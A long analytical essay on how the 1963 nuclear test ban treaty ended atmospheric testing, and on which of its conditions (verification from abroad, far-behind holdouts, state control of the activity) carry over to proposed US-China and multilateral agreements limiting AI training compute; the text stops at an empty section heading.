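The three founders never again tested a nuclear weapon in the air, in space or under water. France and China tested 69 more times in the air, the last in October 1980, but the founders' much larger explosions had ended and fallout dropped quickly. The treaty did far less to slow the arms race. The founders carried out about 1,200 more tests underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold in just over twenty years.

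### Tests before and after August 1963

The table divides each power's tests at the signing on 5 August 1963. Some figures are approximate because published counts differ slightly.

| State | In the three environments, before | In the three environments, after | Underground, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | About 700 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | About 490 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 22 |
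| France | 4 | 46 | About 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Adding the underground tests before the treaty and the later tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea brings the total to about 2,056, the world total given by the Arms Control Association (2025). The American government's total of 1,054 is slightly higher than the table implies because it includes 24 British tests in Nevada. Burr and Montford place 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, but that figure seems to include the four in the Sahara.

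The number of tests understates the change, because the bombs France and China tested were mostly smaller. The UN estimates that all tests in the atmosphere released as much energy as 440 million tons of TNT. France and China account for about 31 million tons of that. The tests of 1962, all American or Soviet, account for about 170 million.

### How quickly the fallout fell

Strontium-90 fallout peaked in 1963, because debris from the big tests of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down from the stratosphere. By UN estimates, about 97 petabecquerels reached the ground in the northern hemisphere that year, compared with about 6 in 1967. (One petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) Levels in food fell more slowly, since plants also take up strontium already in the soil.

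Carbon-14 took longer to decline. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which spreads through the atmosphere as carbon dioxide. By the mid-1960s the air in the northern hemisphere held nearly twice the natural amount. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so hardly any has decayed since. The level fell because the oceans and plants absorbed most of the excess, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, diluted the rest. By 1990 the excess was down to roughly a fifth of its peak.

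The average person's radiation dose from nuclear testing peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the natural background dose, and by 2000 it had fallen to about a twentieth of that peak. The average is a poor guide to the doses of people who lived near test sites. In July 1974, for example, the cloud from a French test drifted over Tahiti.

Estimates of the deaths from fallout vary widely. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, puts them at hundreds of thousands worldwide. That figure depends on assumptions about the harm from very small doses, which nobody can measure directly. Whatever the death toll, three more years like 1962 would have more than doubled the total explosive power released into the air.

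### Would the founders have stopped anyway?

The three powers had already paused atmospheric testing when they signed the treaty. The United States last tested in the atmosphere in November 1962, the Soviet Union in December 1962, and Britain in 1958. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume.

But the earlier moratorium was not backed by a treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962 after it ended. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to test in every environment. Without a treaty, the superpowers would probably have resumed testing in the air within a few years. The Soviet Union had started its 1961 series within days of announcing it. A party to the treaty must give three months' notice before withdrawing, so its rival has time to prepare.

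The treaty was not the only cause of the halt in atmospheric testing. By August 1963 the United States had carried out more than a hundred underground tests, so its laboratories could continue their work underground. The treaty probably does more to explain why the halt lasted than why it began.

Compliance with the treaty was imperfect. In January 1965 a Soviet nuclear explosion that dug a reservoir in Kazakhstan sent radioactive debris over Japan, and in 1968 an American explosion in Nevada sent some over Canada. Both seem to have broken the rule on debris crossing borders. In September 1979 an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash far to the south of Africa. A double flash is the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, but a White House panel thought this one was probably something else. Many analysts suspect a test by Israel, which had joined the treaty in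 1964.

### How French tests in the air ended

France opened its Pacific test range in July 1966 and exploded its first hydrogen bomb there in August 1968. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. They could not hold France to a treaty it had never joined, so Australia argued that general international law forbade such tests, and that dropping fallout on Australian territory without consent violated its sovereignty.

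France replied that the court had no jurisdiction over its national defence, and sent no lawyers. On 22 June 1973 the judges voted 8 to 6 for an interim order requiring France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, and made a similar order for New Zealand. France tested anyway that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate near the test site with a cabinet minister on board, and Australian trade unions boycotted French goods. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, although this did not affect the cases already under way.

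France then changed course. In June 1974 the office of its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to move underground once that summer's tests were over. The president and two of his ministers later said much the same in public. On 20 December the court ruled, by 9 votes to 6, that there was nothing left to decide. Its reasoning went like this:

1. A government can bind itself in law by a public statement if it intends to be bound.
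2. No other government has to accept the promise or give anything in return.
3. The French president and ministers had told the whole world that the tests would end, and other states could rely on that.
4. Australia and New Zealand had wanted the tests to stop, so they had what they came for.

Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked the court to declare the tests unlawful, and that a promise to stop did not answer that request. The court never ruled on whether testing in the atmosphere breaks international law. In 1995, when France resumed underground tests after a three-year pause, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests.

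The lawsuits probably affected what France said more than when it moved its tests underground. France carried out its first underground test in the Pacific in June 1975, so it must have begun preparing well before the judgment. By then it also had a hydrogen bomb and needed atmospheric tests less than it had in 1963. But the lawsuits made the change of policy a legal obligation, which de Gaulle had refused to accept by treaty. The 1963 ban helped indirectly, because France was testing in the atmosphere after more than a hundred governments had agreed not to.

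### How Chinese tests in the air ended

China had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so nobody could bring a similar case against it. It carried out its first underground test in 1969 but kept testing in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, sixteen years after its first nuclear test. In March 1986 its premier, Zhao Ziyang, said publicly that China would not test in the atmosphere again.

China's reasons for ending its tests in the air in 1980 are less clear than France's. It could test underground by then, and it was seeking trade with the West and a larger role in international bodies, including the disarmament talks in Geneva, which it joined that year. The treaty may have made testing in the air more embarrassing, but China did not stop until seventeen years after it was signed. Neither China nor France ever joined the 1963 treaty, though both signed the comprehensive test ban treaty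 of 1996.

### Why no founder withdrew

The Soviet Union had reserved the right to reconsider the treaty over French tests, and the United States had done the same over a Chinese test. Two days after China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, President Johnson said the United States would keep supporting the treaty and called on China to join.

Moscow did nothing about France either. France carried out its first test in the Pacific on 2 July 1966, the day after de Gaulle ended a state visit to the Soviet Union. He had announced that spring that France was leaving NATO's integrated command, which gave the Soviet government a strong reason to stay on good terms with him.

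Both holdouts were also a long way behind. The warhead figures are later estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | 1945 | 1949 | 1960 | 1964 |
| First hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Tests by August 1963 | About 330 | About 220 | 8 | 0 |
| Warheads around 1970 | About 26,000 | About 12,000 | Under 50 | Under 100 |

France and China trailed the superpowers by about fifteen years in hydrogen bombs and by thousands of warheads. China was catching up fast in technology, going from its first bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years, but a handful of tests a year did not threaten the superpowers' lead.

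If the United States or the Soviet Union had left the treaty, it would not have stopped the French and Chinese tests, and the other superpower would have been free to test in the air again. Each superpower feared the other's programme far more than France's or China's. Leaving would also have brought back the fallout and the protests. The treaty already allowed underground tests, so neither superpower needed to leave to keep improving its weapons. This account is partly inference from the governments' interests, but it fits George Ball's advice to Kennedy about the French bomb.

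### What the Joint Chiefs got for their support

On 21 July 1963, during the Moscow talks, senior officials met in Washington to discuss how to get the treaty through the Senate. Robert McNamara proposed a paper on whether the ban was in the American interest. John McCone replied that it was too late to ask. If the press found out, he said, the government would appear to have endorsed the ban before examining it. According to the State Department record, McNamara dropped his proposal and the officials agreed instead on a paper arguing for the ban.

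McCone expected protests from the Joint Chiefs, some laboratory directors and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. Some of the military's objections were strange. McNamara recalled in an interview with Kimball and Boese forty years later that he had been told the Soviet Union could cheat by testing behind the moon.

McCone also sounded out senators. Clinton Anderson told him that his colleagues Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would all support the treaty. Jackson would not commit himself over dinner that evening but eventually voted for it, while Russell voted against it. John Pastore was in favour, partly because he hoped the treaty might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" against testing.

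The Chiefs set out their position on 12 August in an eight-page statement that noted their concerns but backed ratification, according to a catalogue entry from the U.S. State Department. They asked for four safeguards:

- a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- weapons laboratories good enough to keep their scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if the treaty failed
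- better means of detecting other countries' tests

Kennedy accepted the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, and promised the weapons laboratories more money. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority required. The treaty would probably have failed if the Chiefs had opposed it, so the safeguards seem to have been necessary to get it approved.

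The United States kept these promises for decades. It held Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests until 1993. Many supporters hoped the treaty would lead to the end of testing, but it came with a promise to test more. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year from 1945 to the signing, and about 24 a year from then until its last test in September 1992.

### The arms race and the spread of the bomb

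Kennedy told Americans on 26 July 1963 that the treaty would ease tensions, end the contamination from atmospheric tests, help slow the spread of nuclear weapons and strengthen American security. The contamination largely ended. Critics focus mainly on what happened to the weapons.

By later estimates, the Soviet Union had about 4,000 warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986. Both superpowers used underground tests to develop smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile. Kimball and Boese also argue that by removing the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a full ban. That seems plausible, since many people had campaigned because of fallout, and underground tests gave them much less to worry about.

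Defenders answer that a full ban was not achievable in 1963, so the alternative was no treaty, and without one the world could have had continued fallout as well as tens of thousands of warheads. Kimball and Boese share many of the critics' regrets but still credit the treaty with setting a precedent for later agreements between the superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, though it is hard to say how much it owed to the 1963 treaty.

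By the end of the 1970s there were probably seven nuclear powers, far fewer than Kennedy had feared: the five in the tables above, India, which had tested once, and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The 1963 treaty probably deserves little of the credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. India had joined it, but the treaty allowed underground tests, and India set off its first nuclear device underground in May 1974. Pakistan's tests in 1998 were also underground, as were all six by North Korea, which never joined. Harriman's claim to Khrushchev that no country could get the bomb without testing in the atmosphere was wrong. A simple uranium bomb may not even need a full test, and South Africa never carried one out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American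 security guarantees and controls on nuclear fuel probably did more.

The treaty did affect how new nuclear powers tested. No country that built a bomb after China has tested one above ground, unless the disputed flash of 1979 was a nuclear test.

### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

The last known nuclear test was North Korea's on 3 September 2017, and the other nuclear powers that have tested held their last tests between 1990 and 1998, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing. "With others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so," he told reporters, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions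 for the time being.

The Russian government took the first statement seriously. On 5 November the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended preparing immediately for tests on Novaya Zemlya, the old Soviet test range in the Arctic, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian defence minister recommends preparations be made for return to nuclear testing* (2025). Vladimir Putin said that Russia should respond if others tested, and told his ministries and secret services to look into it.

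In February 2026 American officials explained whom Trump had meant by "others". They accused Russia of very small nuclear explosions and China of a secret test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. They alleged that China had muffled the explosion in a large underground chamber, a method Albert Latter had worked out. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude of 2.75. The organisation that runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty replied that its stations had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. It could not confidently determine their cause, or that of any event equivalent to less than about 500 tons of TNT (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). American officials put the alleged Chinese explosion at 10 tons (Kimball, 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*).

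China and Russia deny the charges, and the public evidence is inconclusive. Inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur to look for traces until the 1996 treaty is in force.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired the same month. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* describes the halt in testing as one meaningful restraint that remains. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reported that Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned an American test would start a "domino effect".

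American plans are still unclear. Kimball cites an internal document from February in which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, planned to carry out Trump's directive before the end of 2028. The agency has also said it has no technical need for a nuclear explosion. A 1992 law once barred American underground tests after September 1996, but only until another country tested, and several have. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) estimates that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test. It also describes the argument that a new round of tests would benefit Russia and China more than the United States, which has carried out more tests than anyone else and has better computers for simulating them.

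On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that the experiment was meant to improve detection of muffled explosions like those the United States accuses China of conducting. Aleshin's *В США провели испытание по обнаружению ядерных взрывов* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry had already called American preparations for nuclear tests a direct threat to the moratorium and said Russia would respond to any test.

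The 1963 limits still hold. The Congressional Research Service (2025) repeated in December 2025, after Trump's announcement, that the treaty binds the United States. According to a commentary in the National Security Journal, no country with nuclear weapons has signalled that it means to defy these limits. North Korea came closest in September 2017, when its foreign minister suggested that it might test a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it has not done so.

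The treaty would not, however, stop underground tests, the kind now under discussion. China could test anywhere without breaking it, although it has signed the 1996 treaty and says it keeps to its own moratorium. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China in October 2026 to agree to such visits.

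## Who would draft an AI agreement first, according to current proposals?

One of the most detailed draft treaties on advanced AI would start with the United States and China and bring in the rest of the world later. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have announced no limits on what either may build. China wants the United Nations to lead on wider rules, while President Trump opposes any global regulation. Other plans would start with a group of democracies or with the companies that build the models.

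### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round.

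Officials held the first session that September as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House had said the two leaders agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human ability, so a treaty would need a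 clearer definition.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

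Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but he said at one point that this covered "any military decisions" and at another only a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

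At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes paraphrased him in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have not yet produced a text that a third government could join.

### A treaty that starts with two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

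The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. The coalition would admit as many countries as possible over time, but the council would grow more slowly, "as appropriate and necessary", probably by adding powerful states or those with particular leverage over AI development.

Taiwan could be an awkward case. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives it a lot of leverage, but China claims the island as its territory and would be very unlikely to share a council with Taiwan's government.

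The main limits apply to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty sets two thresholds:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train a model without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.

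The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train another on that scale.

The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect a university or a medium-sized company. Even a country without frontier AI would therefore give something up by joining.

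Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If those incentives failed, it could turn to sanctions and visa bans. It would also control exports of AI chips and the supplies and equipment needed to make them, and if necessary, disrupt the development of superintelligence elsewhere.

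They propose such strong measures because they think other developers could catch up quickly. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, a treaty between the two countries could only be a first step.

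### Other ways to choose the founders

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which anyone developing a model above a set compute threshold would have to accept strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the process and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

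The paper's summary names no founding states, but it gives the institutes a central role. The paper lists institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on the list, so a treaty that grew out of this group would either begin without China or have to include a Chinese institute.

Two other plans would admit states based on how they regulate AI or whether they are democracies. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), suggest an international organisation that would check whether each state regulates AI properly. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should first gain a clear lead and then bargain with everyone else.

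| Proposal | Who starts | How others come in | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | They join the coalition, and a few may join its council | Sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of their projects |
| Trager and colleagues | The states that set up the organisation | The organisation certifies that their rules meet its standards | Members refuse imports that depend on their AI, and may deny them chips |
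| Amodei | A coalition of democracies | They support the coalition's strategy in return for a share of AI's benefits | Members block or delay their access to chips |

Some of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review would make membership more valuable by creating a shared laboratory. Tolga Bilge's treaty, for example, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders would have a reason to join beyond avoiding punishment, but the founders would have to share technology that they now guard from each other.

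AI companies may agree on something before governments do. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others made a voluntary safety commitment with the White House, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

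### The case for a small start

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) for starting with two powers, the United States and China. They said only these two had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models, so for a short period they could agree on limits without anyone else. A wider international order could follow.

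A small group can also change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments for this reason. Compute thresholds would need frequent amendment because better algorithms let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, which makes a fixed threshold less strict each year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators may have to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted another treaty, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.

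The drafters would also have to choose the initial compute threshold for regulation, and experts disagree widely on it. The treaty proposals in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Two governments could probably agree on a threshold sooner than 150 could.

But two governments can deadlock. If changing a threshold required both votes on the council, either the United States or China could block a stricter threshold while its own developers benefited from the delay. Adding a third or fourth member would not solve this unless the two countries gave up their vetoes.

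### Those who would not sign with China

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term". He was mainly warning other governments against relying on those regimes' technology, but the same distrust would apply to a treaty. The United States then refused to sign the summit's non-binding declaration, which China signed.

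Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that verification could leak sensitive information, as such critics fear. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Someone who doubts that danger, or who expects China to cheat, has little reason to accept them.

Bessent takes a middle position. He defends the understanding on military AI, but he told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

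Amodei's plan would delay an agreement with China until the democracies could set the terms. He heads an American AI company and so has an interest in the American lead, though that does not make him wrong. His plan depends on how long the lead lasts. If the lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025, the democracies would have little time to organise a coalition and persuade China to accept their offer. Chip controls might lengthen the lead. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

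Some former American officials see a benefit in talks even without a treaty. They told the South China Morning Post in July that safety talks could show Washington how far China's AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable, Chow reports. China would presumably learn similar things about the United States. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making a habit of talks before an emergency.

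### Governments that did not write the rules

Most governments have had little part in writing AI rules. For *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none, which is partly why the body wanted a larger role for the UN. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, made a similar demand at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025.

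China's position is therefore less settled than the two-power plans assume. On 28 September a journalist asked its foreign ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue but said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China may want both direct talks with the United States about AI's dangers and a UN process in which it can present itself as the ally of poorer countries. Guo's answer makes it harder for China to sign a finished treaty with the United States and then tell those countries to accept it.

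The reaction to the Shenzhen summit also suggests how others might respond. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration there that, among other things, defended the immunity of state officials in international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, told Reuters (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). He was not talking about AI, but a two-member council that could decide how many chips a Brazilian university may keep would draw the same complaint.

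This objection seems strongest where a treaty needs help from the governments that join late. Sanctions might force a government to sign, but inspectors would need its cooperation for years afterwards. The objection is a weaker argument for letting everyone draft, because a text that all governments liked would be of little use if the United States or China stayed out.

### The universal route

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that involve all its members. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and report on what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can impose rules, but the United States still objected to the panel. In February 2026 it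 was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 voted in favour.

A framework convention would be a more ambitious version of this route. Governments first agree on a broad treaty with general aims, then add binding details in separate protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the proposal sets two limits based on risk rather than compute. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international joint laboratory could develop a model, and above an "unacceptable" level nobody could until adequate safeguards existed.

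The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, show how slow an open forum can be. Governments discussed these weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a convention whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reported that they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

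The number of governments involved only partly explains the wait. The American and Russian governments would have been reluctant to accept binding rules in a smaller group too, and they are among the states whose participation would matter most. But the consensus procedure let any reluctant government delay the others. The experts now have two years to write a text, which the governments will then have to agree on.

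## Which conditions of 1963 hold for an AI agreement between rivals?

The three powers could draft the 1963 treaty alone and then invite all other states partly because they could detect forbidden tests from abroad and the governments that refused to join were years behind them in nuclear weapons. The United States and China could follow the same procedure for an AI agreement, but they could not count on these conditions.

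| Condition | In 1963 | For AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can detect violations from abroad | Yes, for most tests in the three environments | Mostly fails: outsiders can find a data centre but cannot tell what it is computing |
| Holdouts cannot undo the bargain | France and China were far behind | Holds for training the largest models, fails for copying them |
| What stays legal does not defeat the purpose | Underground tests released little fallout | Probably fails for a limit on AI, unknown for a duty to declare |
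| Signatories control the activity | Governments ran the tests | Fails, though governments can regulate companies |
| Notice of withdrawal gives others time to react | Three months was short beside a lead of years | Unknown, because leads last only months |

### Can rivals see a training run from abroad?

In 1963 each founder watched for forbidden tests with its own instruments, so none of them had to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this kind of arrangement a "closed deal". In an "open deal", the state under suspicion helps its rival check that it is complying, for example by letting inspectors in or handing over records.

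They use a model of two states to work out when each kind is possible. One state could secretly build a weapon, and the other tries to catch it. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, a closed deal can deter cheating if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

- *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
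- *S* is what the deal saves the two states compared with having no deal.
- *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught.
- *k* is the cost of the effort.

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The rival needs a better chance of detecting a secret effort if that effort is likely to succeed sooner. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs a 44 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the rival needs a 76 per cent chance of detection.

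The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s without inspectors. Battleships suited a closed deal because they took years to build in open shipyards, whereas developers can train an AI model in months inside a building.

When outside observation is not enough to verify compliance, a state can admit inspectors, but they will also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman therefore set a maximum on openness as well as a minimum. Above the maximum, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because they wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Britain opposed inspections between the wars because it did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

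Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that AI makes this conflict worse. He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a set amount of compute. Companies keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips, and a joint office compares the records with chip inventories. Then a cycle begins:

1. Each government fears what its rival could learn from the records, so it hands over as little as possible.
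2. Thin records leave doubt about whether it is cheating.
3. The rival analyses the records with AI, which catches more cheating but also uncovers more secrets.
4. Opponents of the treaty point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

A rival could learn from even routine records. It might infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of reports, and how reliable a country's computers are from a pattern of breakdowns. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems.

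For these reasons, Daley thinks a better monitor can "narrow the space for agreement". Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, had already argued more generally that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. In the model, better analysis lets a monitor reach the minimum with less access, but it also lets the monitor learn more secrets from whatever access it has. If the second effect is larger, the maximum can fall below the minimum, making a deal impossible.

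Each step in the cycle is plausible, but nobody has tried such a regime, so the strength of the effect is unknown. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is one encouraging precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. By 1987 the two sides had settled on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Daley wants similar records for AI, which would show whether a party is complying and reveal little else. He reports that researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not against a determined government.

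Domestic politics may sometimes help a treaty. According to a summary on the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

The founders of an AI agreement may need inspectors, even though the founders of the 1963 treaty did without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no inspectors, and it covers work that outsiders can rarely see. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

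AI falls somewhere between nuclear tests and biological weapons in how easily rivals could verify an agreement. Daley borrows a contrast from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) between a missile silo, which satellites can find and which has one use, and a fermenter, which might hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the army.

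Counting chips from outside is also hard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. A monitor who did not know about those chips could not tell whether China's declarations were complete.

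An AI agreement also needs faster detection than the 1963 treaty did. Learning about a nuclear test the next day was early enough, because one more explosion barely changed the military balance. By the time a government learns of a secret training run, the developer may already have finished and copied the model.

### Could a holdout undo the bargain?

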